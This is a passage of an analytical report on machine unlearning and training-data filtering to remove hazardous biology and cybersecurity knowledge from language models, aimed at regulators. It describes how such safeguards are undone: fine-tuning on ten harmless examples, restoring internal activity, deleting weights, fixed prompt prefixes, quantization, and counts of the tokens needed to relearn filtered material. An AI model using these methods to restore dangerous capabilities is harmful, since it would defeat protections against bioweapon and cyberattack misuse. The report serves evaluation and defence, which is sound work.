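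RMU works on a model's internal representations. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, and the next layer works from that list. RMU fine-tunes a few of the lower layers on two collections of text. The forget set for biology consists of published papers from which the experts drew the questions, and the retain set consists of ordinary text such as Wikipedia articles. On the forget set, RMU pushes the representations towards a fixed random direction. On the retain set, it keeps them as they were. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, write the quantity that RMU minimises as

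$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{F}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{R}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $D_F$ and $D_R$ are the forget and retain sets, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in a text $x$. $M_\theta(t)$ and $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ are the representations of token $t$ in the model under training and in the original model. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is the random direction, $c$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ weights the second term. The first term is small when every hazardous text produces the same noise, and the second is small when the model represents ordinary text as it did before training.

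Neither term measures whether the facts are still in the weights. RMU only changes how the model responds to hazardous topics. Łucki and colleagues found that once a prompt contains a hazardous concept, RMU distorts the representations of all later tokens and the model produces gibberish.

### The original results

In the first version of the WMDP paper, the method was called CUT and steered the model's representations towards a "novice" direction, meant to capture ignorance of the topic, instead of a random one. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its computer security score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The model's score on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The three older methods tested in the paper did much worse. LLMU, for example, lowered the biology score only to 59.5% but cut the MMLU score to 45.2%.

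"The WMDP Benchmark" also tested the model on 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. The model's scores on these were close to its WMDP scores both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a fair proxy for the unpublished ones. But the method removed too much, including a good deal of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need.

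Li and colleagues knew that a model might hide knowledge instead of losing it. In February 2024, Aengus Lynch and colleagues had extracted supposedly unlearned knowledge from a model's internal representations about as easily as from those of the original model. Li and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read the right answers off their own unlearned model's representations. It did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make a larger model answer two of the questions. The search succeeded on the original version within 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. They took these results as evidence that the method did more than mask the knowledge.

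The method's developers wrote in the same paper that it does not prevent relearning in open models, and they recommended it for models that a company keeps on its own servers. They therefore disclosed the weakness that matters most for an open-weight model when they published the method, but a regulator who looked only at the scores could easily have missed it.

### Ten harmless examples

Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai produced the first outside result against RMU in July 2024, when they published a technique for reversing its effect on a model's internal activity. According to Łucki and colleagues, the technique brings the biology score back to 54.2%.

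In September Łucki and colleagues published a much broader test on the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B. They also tested Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the answers a model should forget. For comparison, they trained the same base model to refuse questions on the forbidden topics, using a standard technique called DPO. In every test they counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal could not hide an answer.

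| WMDP biology score, % | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any safeguard | 64.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| With the safeguard | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| After changing internal activity, with the weights untouched | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| After deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| With a fixed piece of text in front of each question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

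The ten examples came from a collection that contained none of the knowledge being tested. Ten texts couldn't have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in its weights. With 1,000 such examples, all three models regained their full scores. The fourth row of the table is even stronger evidence against RMU, because the model did as well as the original without any further training.

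These results are consistent with the linear probe's. Łucki and colleagues also tried to read answers from the RMU model's intermediate layers and got no more than 31.8% accuracy, so the noise does make the knowledge unreadable there. The later researchers got different results because they removed the noise, whereas Li and colleagues had tested whether someone could read the knowledge through it.

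RMU also did no better than refusal training, which is not meant to remove knowledge. NPO was the most robust of the three, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. But their version cut the MMLU score by six points, compared with one point for RMU.

### Testing with held-out facts

If fine-tuning on harmless texts restores a model's knowledge of a dangerous topic, that is good evidence that unlearning only suppressed the knowledge. An attacker would more likely fine-tune on texts about the topic itself. A high score on questions about the topic is then ambiguous, because the model may have learnt the facts from those texts. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, October 2024) presents a test that distinguishes recovered knowledge from newly learnt knowledge.

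The tester splits the facts that the method was supposed to remove into two groups, chosen so that nobody could guess the second from the first. Birthdays work well because one person's birthday reveals nothing about another's. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on the first group, then asks only about the second. If the model answers correctly, it can't have learnt those facts from the fine-tuning, so they were still in its weights after unlearning.

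The result is easiest to read as a share of the lost knowledge. Let $a_0$ be the accuracy before unlearning, $a_1$ the accuracy on the held-out facts after fine-tuning, and $g$ the accuracy of guessing. The recovery share is

$$R = \frac{a_1 - g}{a_0 - g}$$

Suppose a model scored 80% before unlearning, guessing gives 25%, and the model scores 69% on the held-out facts after fine-tuning. Then

$$R = \frac{69 - 25}{80 - 25} = \frac{44}{55} = 80\%$$

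Dividing 69 by 80 would give 86%, which is too high because it counts lucky guesses. By that measure, a model that guessed every answer would appear to have recovered 31%.

The tester also needs to apply the same fine-tuning to a control, a similar model that never learnt the facts. The control might score slightly above 25% because the fine-tuning teaches it the form of the questions or because some facts are easier to guess than the tester thought. If it scores 31%, its recovery share is 11% even though it had nothing to recover, and most of the unlearned model's 80% is real recovery. If it scores 60%, its share is 64%, and the test provides little evidence about the unlearning method.

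A rule could use a limit on the recovery share to decide when a method loses its approval, but the test would need enough questions to measure that share precisely. With 150 held-out questions, an accuracy of 69% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the true recovery share could be anything from two-thirds to more than nine-tenths. That is precise enough to tell 80% from 11%, but a regulator who set the limit at 75% would need a much larger test.

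Deeb and Roger applied their test to RMU and two other methods. For facts the models had learnt in their original training, fine-tuning recovered 88% of the models' pre-unlearning accuracy. They also warn against testing methods on invented facts taught to the model by fine-tuning, a common shortcut that lets researchers know exactly what the model has to forget. Such tests may make a method look more robust than it is on knowledge from the original training, the usual source of dangerous knowledge.

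In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (November 2025) ran the same test on several methods, including their own, KUnBR. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B scored 65.6% on their WMDP questions and Zephyr-7B scored 59.2%. The recovery shares below are calculated from their scores using the formula above.

| Method | Llama-3-8B after unlearning, % | Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning, % | Recovery share, Llama-3-8B | Recovery share, Zephyr-7B |
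|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.2 | 66.8 | 103% | 94% |
| RMU | 29.9 | 64.9 | 98% | 93% |
| NPO | 35.6 | 58.4 | 82% | 72% |
| KUnBR | 29.2 | 38.8 | 34% | 52% |

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs training in reverse to make the right answers less likely. Immediately after unlearning, gradient ascent, RMU and KUnBR scored within a point of each other on Llama-3-8B, so an inspector who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to prefer one method over another.

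Guo and colleagues measure recovery differently, as the rise in accuracy from after unlearning to after fine-tuning. A method that removed little knowledge can look good on this measure. On a set of invented birthdays, where the original model scored 99.3%, NPO cut the score only to 71.3%, and fine-tuning raised it to 78.3%. With KUnBR, fine-tuning raised the score from 36.9% to 43.9%. Both scores rose by seven points, although the NPO model still got most of the birthdays right after unlearning.

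### Image classifiers and the missing control

Researchers have found the same pattern in image recognition, where it is easier to define what a model should forget. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee et al., February 2026) compared 12 methods of making an image classifier forget one category, such as birds. The researchers located the internal features that the original model used to recognise the category. They then restored those features in the unlearned model, without changing its weights, and checked whether it recognised the category again.

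Eight of the 12 methods failed clearly. In both data sets, the restored model recognised more than 80% of the pictures in the forgotten category at one or more of the three layers tested. Six of the eight had scored zero on these pictures in both data sets before restoration, so they would have passed an ordinary test. Only EU-K had no restored accuracy at any layer. It resets some of the model's layers, which destroys whatever they held.

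One of the eight methods that failed was retraining without the forgotten category, which is supposed to be the ideal. Jang and colleagues explain that they retrained from a model that had already learnt from a much larger collection of pictures, and that it kept general features from that training. If so, the retrained model was not a clean control. Their procedure may also overstate recovery, because it takes feature values from the original model and amplifies them tenfold before inserting them, so some of the recognition could come from the inserted values. The fairest reading is that the eight methods did no better than a model that still had the earlier training, and that output scores did not show this.

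The standard test for untraining, whether the model matches a retrained one, can also mislead because researchers usually run it only on the original examples. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) altered pictures the model was meant to forget, so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. For more than 7% of these pictures in one standard data set, the unlearned model still recognised altered versions that a retrained model got wrong. They also prove, under some assumptions, that such disagreements are unavoidable for inputs with many dimensions, such as pictures, unless the two models match exactly.

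### Why the knowledge returns so easily

Several groups have independently traced the suppression to a small part of the model. Łucki and colleagues restored much of the RMU model's biology score by deleting 0.9% of its weights. Guo and colleagues argue that unlearning mostly changes a few "cover layers", which filter out the harmful content while the other layers keep it. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how unlearning turns weights that had played no part in producing an answer into weights that suppress it.

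These accounts fit how developers train the models. An unlearning objective usually rewards a model for no longer giving certain answers, and training finds the smallest change that achieves this. Blocking an answer takes a smaller change than removing everything that produces it. Developers also want to preserve the model's other abilities, which further favours small changes. The resulting suppression is shallow, and later training can easily disturb it.

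Users might accidentally restore knowledge that unlearning has suppressed. A hospital, for example, might do this to an open-weight model's knowledge of pathogens by fine-tuning the model on discharge letters. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a November 2024 report by Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland that ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data brings back supposedly removed knowledge. Jin and colleagues saw the same effect in a recent model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Its score on biology questions fell from 83.2% to 44.1% after unlearning with RMU, then rose to 78.3% after standard fine-tuning on 250 million tokens.

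Li, Li and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues as evidence that even compressing a model can bring suppressed knowledge back. The compression method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model takes less memory, and people routinely use it to run open-weight models on ordinary computers. A likely reason knowledge returns is that if unlearning changed a weight only slightly, the weight may round to the same value as it would have before unlearning. Quantization adds no new information, so any knowledge that returns must have been in the model already.

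### TAR and resistance to tampering

Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in August 2024 to deal with this problem in open-weight models. During TAR training, the developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how much dangerous knowledge returns. The developer then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would recover less, and repeats the process with other attacks. Ideally, fine-tuning the released model then recovers little of the dangerous knowledge.

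TAR's goal suits open-weight models better than RMU's because it accounts for attackers' fine-tuning from the start. But the developer can train against only some of the possible attacks, and an attacker can choose another. Łucki and colleagues say TAR prevents some fine-tuning attacks but has no effect on others.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR before the end of 2024. Jin and colleagues summarise the finding more broadly, saying that later training routinely undoes the safeguards on open-weight models. They add that TAR and similar methods make suppressed knowledge harder to recover but leave it in the weights.

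TAR is harder for a regulator to judge than RMU. TAR's developers, unlike RMU's, claimed that it would withstand fine-tuning, and this was true for the attacks they had trained it against. A rule that requires a method to be "tamper-resistant" therefore means little unless it also specifies which attacks the method must withstand, and someone other than the developer should choose some of those attacks.

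### From publication to failure

| Method | Published | First published failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | October 2023 | November 2024: Doshi and Stickland recover moderate amounts of knowledge with prompts alone | 13 months |
| RMU | March 2024 | July 2024: Arditi and Chughtai's technique restores the biology score to 54.2% | 4 months |
| NPO | April 2024 | September 2024: Łucki and colleagues restore the biology score to 52.7% with ten harmless examples | 5 months |
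| TAR | August 2024 | By December 2024: Qi and colleagues' re-test | At most 5 months |

Three of the four methods lasted five months or less, less time than the seven and a half months NIST took to withdraw the redundant SP 800-102. The times are upper limits, because someone may have published an earlier failure elsewhere. LLMU's limit of 13 months is especially high, because Li and colleagues had already found in March 2024 that it removed little of the biology knowledge. RMU's time would be zero if the table included its developers' warning about relearning.

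NPO's inventors proposed it as a general unlearning method. Łucki and colleagues adapted it to dangerous knowledge themselves, so it might have performed better with other settings.

These failures were found quickly partly because the research is open. Anyone could download the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, so other groups could start testing it immediately. A company's secret method might go years without a published failure because nobody outside the company could examine it. A rule that favored methods without known failures would reward this secrecy.

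### Newer methods that claim deeper removal

Researchers have responded with methods that try to remove the knowledge itself. Guo and colleagues' KUnBR first estimates which layers hold most of it by measuring how strongly each layer's weights affect the answers to be forgotten. It then takes those layers from a partly unlearned model, inserts them into the original model and repeats the unlearning there. The original model has no layers that suppress the knowledge, so training has to change the inserted layers themselves.

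KUnBR's recovery share on Llama-3-8B is 34%, a large improvement on RMU's 98%. On Zephyr-7B its recovery share is 52%, so it is much less effective on that model. A regulator who approved KUnBR because of the Llama-3-8B result would need to test it again on every new model.

Li, Li and colleagues restrict which weights unlearning may change. For each weight $\theta_i$ they calculate

$$A_i = \theta_i \,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

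where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the forbidden answer $y$ to the question $x$. If $A_i$ is positive, the weight helps to produce the answer. If it is zero or negative, the weight does nothing towards the answer or works against it. Their method, FDCU, holds the second group almost still so that training can't turn those weights into suppressors. A separate restriction protects weights that matter for ordinary tasks. On a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, FDCU cut the WMDP biology score to 30.9%, and retraining on a fifth of the forget set raised it only to 31.5%.

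That retraining may have been too gentle to prove much. Under the same attack on the same model, the score after gradient ascent rose only from 36.7% to 42.3%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct it rose from 37.6% to 52.4%, whereas Guo and colleagues saw it return to the full original score on Llama-3-8B. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differ. But if an attack can't undo even the weakest method, resisting that attack is weak evidence that a new method has removed the knowledge.

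In October 2026 Jin and colleagues proposed a more drastic change, called REX, for mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many separate blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. REX adds new experts and trains the model so that hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the old ones. The old experts gradually lose the hazardous knowledge because nothing in training maintains it. The developer then removes the new experts, cleans up the remaining model with a light application of RMU, and publishes it. Authorised researchers can have the full model.

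On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, REX cut the biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%. The same 250 million tokens of fine-tuning that raised the RMU model's score to 78.3% raised the REX model's to 42.8%. However, Jin and colleagues describe putting the removable experts back before this fine-tuning and cutting them out again afterwards, which lets the experts absorb any hazardous knowledge that returns. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have these experts, so the result seems to be better evidence of what a developer can safely do before release than of what a user could undo later.

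All these figures come from the methods' developers, as RMU's first scores did. Testing has also changed less than the methods. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 13 unlearning methods, notes that those that change a model's weights rely on the assumption that its answers to test questions are enough to show what it still knows. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presented UUE as better than RMU because it left lower scores on WMDP and slightly higher ones on MMLU, the same benchmarks on which RMU had looked successful in 2024.

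### Raising the cost, or staying behind an interface

RMU's defenders can fairly reply that its critics tested it under conditions it wasn't designed for. Li and colleagues meant it for companies that serve a model over the internet, whose customers can't delete the model's weights or change its internal activity. When Doshi and Stickland used only prompts, roughly as such customers would, they recovered moderate amounts of knowledge, less than Łucki and colleagues did with full access. Any customer could type the fixed text that raised RMU's score to 53.9%, but Łucki and colleagues needed access to the model's internals to find it.

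Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface. Screening the customer's data isn't enough, because ten harmless examples would pass any check for dangerous content. Li and colleagues propose that the company apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before it puts the model into service. The company can also repeat the process whenever someone finds a better method, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do after release.

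When users can reach a model only through an interface, developers can also use methods that leave its weights unchanged. One of them, ECO, detects questions on forbidden topics and scrambles them before they reach the model. Łucki and colleagues don't count this as unlearning, and anyone with the weights could run the model without the detector. ECO may still be useful on a company's own servers, as long as nobody assumes it has removed the knowledge from the model.

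Another reply is that choosing the right option in a quiz is much easier than giving useful help. Łucki and colleagues found that some of their most effective texts restored the RMU model's quiz score without restoring its ability to hold a conversation. Others made it talk normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. This limits what those attacks achieved, but the reply is weak against fine-tuning, which restored the quiz score and left the model's general abilities almost unchanged.

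A safeguard can also be worth having if it only makes an attack harder. RMU adds almost no work for someone who can already fine-tune a model, since ten short texts are enough to undo it. KUnBR and TAR may add more, and how much is worth requiring depends on the attacker's alternatives. The biology forget set consisted of published papers, so a patient attacker could teach the material even to a model that had lost it, but removal can at least force the attacker to do that teaching. The natural comparison is with a model trained on filtered data, which has no such knowledge to suppress.

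## Filtering of training data, and how much retraining undoes it

RMU failed because training on ten harmless texts brought back dangerous knowledge that was still hidden in the model. A model trained on filtered data has no such knowledge to bring back, except for whatever slipped past the filter, but anyone who has the weights can teach it the material that was removed. A filter's strength therefore depends on how much dangerous material it lets through and how much further training is needed to teach the model the rest.

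In August 2025, researchers reported that filtered models had withstood about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the biology papers the filter was meant to exclude. In 2026, another group needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to make a smaller filtered model match an unfiltered one. Both results can be right because the two groups measured different things, so a regulator who wants to approve filtering has to decide which measurement matters.

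### How to build a filter

A modern training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents in two stages to limit computation. A keyword screen checked every document, and a slower classifier checked only those the screen flagged.

A language model extracted technical terms for the keyword list from the papers in the WMDP biology forget set. Terms that were also common in general biology were dropped, leaving 6,178. The screen flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. About 92% of the documents in the main training set passed without any further check.

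The classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents, estimates the probability that a text belongs with the dangerous papers. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold for rejecting a text low, at about 1%.

Recall is the share of relevant documents that a filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are relevant. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the keyword screen had a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 44.0%. At those rates, screening a collection with 10,000 relevant documents would catch about 9,820, miss 180, and also flag about 12,500 harmless documents. A developer who deleted everything flagged would lose a lot of useful science. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents partly with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared.

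The recall figure may be too high because most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, while the same facts also appear in news reports, lectures and exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite papers in these forms to give the classifier more varied examples, but this helps only to the extent that the rewritten texts resemble real ones.

Knowledge can also leak through a few words in an otherwise harmless document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learnt some basic French from phrases quoted on English web pages. Rathi and Radford's filter works on single tokens. It keeps the document but either stops the model from learning to predict the flagged tokens or replaces them with a placeholder. They tested it by trying to remove medical knowledge while preserving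 knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did.

### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more science in it.

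The "strong filter" removed everything the keyword screen flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. The "weak filter" was the same in the first phase, but in the second it removed only the documents the classifier selected, which were 5.0% of the total.

Running both stages of the filter on all the data would have added 0.83% to the computing needed for training. A $476,000 compute contract covered all of the project's pretraining runs. The filter is therefore cheap, and the main expense is training a new model whenever someone finds a flaw in the filter.

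O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the test. A model could score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, and three language models all got 405 of the questions right from the answer options alone. Removing those questions left 868. The researchers also ran a cloze test, which gives the model the question without listing the four options together and checks which answer it assigns the highest probability.

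| Score, % | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice (868 questions) | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biology, cloze (1,076 questions) | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the cloze test, but on multiple choice they lost only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may be test-taking skill, since removing 405 questions can't have eliminated every shortcut. The filters caused little or no loss of general ability.

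The unfiltered model was also weak in biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the original WMDP questions, and they say their models can't compete with other open models of the same size. A more capable model might infer more of the missing facts from the biology the filter leaves in the training data.

### Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the forget set twice over, for a total of 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this substantially, by their estimate more than ten times as well as existing safeguards that developers add after training. None of the ten earlier studies they compared had tested a safeguard for more than 3,000 steps.

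Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia articles also left their biology scores unchanged. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a trained model's processing of dangerous text. A firm that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

The protection is more modest against a deliberate attacker. Each attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors, about 0.2% of the processor time that went into training the model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 305 million tokens is not very much, because anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the shortage of good text to be the main obstacle, and note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. That sum probably overstates the cost of the texts, because it also paid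 for writing test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. But dangerous material may be harder to compile than the fairly harmless papers in WMDP, a question O'Brien and colleagues leave to later research.

A University of Oxford statement quotes Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper makes the more cautious claim that filtering and circuit breaking are useful but not unbreakable. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) published a shorter, peer-reviewed version with the same findings at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

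O'Brien and colleagues limit their claim about filtering to the removal of knowledge. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. Filtering probably works better for scientific knowledge because a model can't easily improvise facts it lacks, whereas being abusive takes few facts. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data with medical text filtered out learnt to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. A rule that required data filtering for every kind of harm would therefore cover some harms for which it doesn't work.

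### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A language model can use facts it has never learnt if someone puts them in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this undermines the removal of knowledge as a way to control what a model does. They imagine a model that knows about cats and stripes but whose developer has removed its knowledge of tigers. A user can explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can then reason about tigers. The developer could prevent this only by removing the model's knowledge of stripes and cats too, which would make it worse at reasoning about other animals, such as zebras.

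Shumailov and colleagues' argument applies even to perfect unlearning and to filtering, since both can at best produce a model that never saw the material, and the user can explain tigers to that model too. They offered examples instead of measurements, but a year later O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models. They wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked each one with and without the paper's abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well.

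Circuit breaking worked better here. Models trained with it often failed even when the answer was in the prompt, because the method interferes with how a model processes the topic, whatever the source of the facts. Combining it with filtering partly covered both weaknesses. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstract, all the defences failed.

This weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who already has the right document gets less help from a model that repeats it. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about search tools. The weakness matters more if the model can combine several documents or find the relevant ones itself. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to screen a model's inputs and outputs, which they can enforce only on their own servers.

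The same property can be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users.

### Counting the tokens needed to catch up

If every filtered model can eventually learn the missing material, the natural measure of a filter is how much text that takes. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, count the tokens of fine-tuning that bring a protected model level with one trained on unfiltered data. They use loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Let $L_0$ be the unfiltered model's loss on biomedical papers that none of the models has seen, and $L_a(n)$ the protected model's loss after fine-tuning on $n$ tokens with settings $a$. The relearning cost is then

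$$N = \min_{a}\,\min\{\,n : L_a(n) \le L_0\,\}$$

The outer minimum uses the best attack settings that the researchers tried. An attacker who finds better settings will need fewer tokens, so a measured $N$ is an upper limit on the minimum number of tokens needed.

Glarou and Jaggi trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models this small know enough about it for the effect to be measurable. Their basic filter removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of the training tokens. They compared it with token filtering, RMU applied to the filtered model after training, and their own method, which trains the model against medical text during pretraining. The fine-tuning texts came from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

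| Method, largest model | Rise in loss on medical questions before fine-tuning | Tokens needed to catch up | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 million | 20.4× |

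An inspector who tested these models before fine-tuning would have ranked RMU first, but RMU increased the amount of fine-tuning needed to catch up by only 50%. The model with document filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens of papers, about the length of a novel, to catch up.

That figure is about 3,000 times smaller than the 305 million tokens in the Deep Ignorance experiments. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study tested its models. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning which drug treats which disease. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on particular facts, which fine-tuning has to teach more or less one by one. They also used larger models, a different subject and a different filter.

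A measurement of how much retraining restores filtered knowledge applies only to the model, texts and test used, whereas a DES key has the same length for every user. A rule requiring "resistance to 100 million tokens" would therefore mean little unless it specified all three. The regulator would also have to say whether a model fails when it can imitate papers on the topic or when it can answer questions about them. Testing with questions comes closer to measuring the harm, but it requires a large set of secret facts. Imitation can be measured by loss, which is easier to obtain and changes smoothly, so it is useful for comparing methods in the same experiment.

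The choice of measure also affects whether filtering seems to work better as models get larger. Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For their largest models, the reduction was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering, and it grew with every increase in model size. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the retraining needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million tokens for the smallest model to 0.10 million for a model nine times as large. Token filtering became only a little harder to undo. Larger filtered models may fall further behind their unfiltered counterparts and still catch up as quickly, since larger models tend to learn more from each example.

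### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's method starts with pretraining, whereas the unlearning methods that failed in 2024 all acted on a finished model. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the filtered data, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which makes it worse at predicting them. The ordinary training that follows repairs most of the damage to its performance on other subjects.

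Gradient ascent on a finished model did worst in Guo and colleagues' test, and fine-tuning restored all of the lost knowledge. When used during pretraining, gradient ascent made it about three times as hard to retrain the filtered model to the level of an unfiltered one at the smallest size, and 20 times as hard at the largest. Suppression is not always the weaker option, and a regulator who had ruled it out after RMU's failure would have excluded the strongest method in this comparison.

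The result also complicates the distinction between suppression and removal. If a method has removed some knowledge, restoring it should take about as much text as teaching it to a model that never had it. But the suppressed model needed 20 times as much text as a model trained only on the filtered data. Glarou and Jaggi don't know whether the suppressed model contains less medical knowledge than the filtered model or stores related knowledge in a way that makes medicine harder to learn. The filtered model is also an imperfect control, since some medical text will have slipped through the filter.

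Much of the suppression's effect depends on the filter. Glarou and Jaggi tried suppression on unfiltered data at the smallest model size. Catching up still took more retraining, but suppression did more damage to general ability for the same protection. They suspect that a larger model trained on unfiltered data could learn the medicine anyway, despite the occasional training steps that push against it.

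Small changes in the procedure can also make suppression look stronger than it is. Training software keeps running averages of recent adjustments to the weights. When Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and suppression share these averages in a small model, the loss on medical papers rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when they kept the averages separate. But nearly all the extra medical loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and catching up took almost the same amount of fine-tuning in both cases, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as with filtering alone. Sharing the averages also made the model much worse at biology.

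Even the best result is small in absolute terms, since the 2.09 million tokens that undid the model's protection are about 0.01% of its pretraining data, and an attacker could process them quickly. On medical questions, the token-filtered model's resistance had caught up with the suppressed model's by the end of the longest attack. Glarou and Jaggi have not yet combined the two methods. They pretrained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

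### The viruses left out of Evo 2

Evo 2 is a family of open-weight models trained on DNA sequences instead of text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. They wanted to keep the models from becoming good at designing or analysing such viruses.

This filter was simpler to build than one for web pages because sequence databases record which organism a genome comes from. A developer can exclude a whole group by its label, without using keywords. But the excluded genomes are easy to get from public databases, so there is less reason here to share O'Brien and colleagues' hope that a shortage of text would hold attackers back. Genomes also share many patterns across species, so a model may learn something relevant from the organisms that remain.

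*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) uses the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 to test both risks. One part of the evaluation tests relearning by checking whether fine-tuning on some viral sequences improves the model's handling of viral sequences more generally. This is similar to the held-out-facts test for unlearning. The other parts look for information about viral traits in the model's internal representations, before and after fine-tuning. Evaluating only the sequences the model writes could miss this information.

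*ViroBench* (2026), a benchmark of DNA models on viral sequences, tested versions of Evo 2 with 1, 7 and 40 billion parameters. All three had nearly the same match scores on short coding sequences, between 26.9% and 27.3%. DNA has four letters, so random guessing would get about 25% if the score counts matching letters. The low scores could mean that excluding viral genomes from the training data worked, but the task may also be hard for any model. To separate these explanations, researchers would need an otherwise identical model trained with the excluded genomes.

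### Larger language models

Filtering is also hard to test at the scale of commercial language models, because the test needs a matching unfiltered model. *Deep Ignorance*, which used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, still seems to be the largest public test of filtering on language models. The two experiments from 2026 used smaller models. Jin and colleagues worked with a 35-billion-parameter model that year, but their method, REX, starts from a model that has already learnt the hazardous knowledge.

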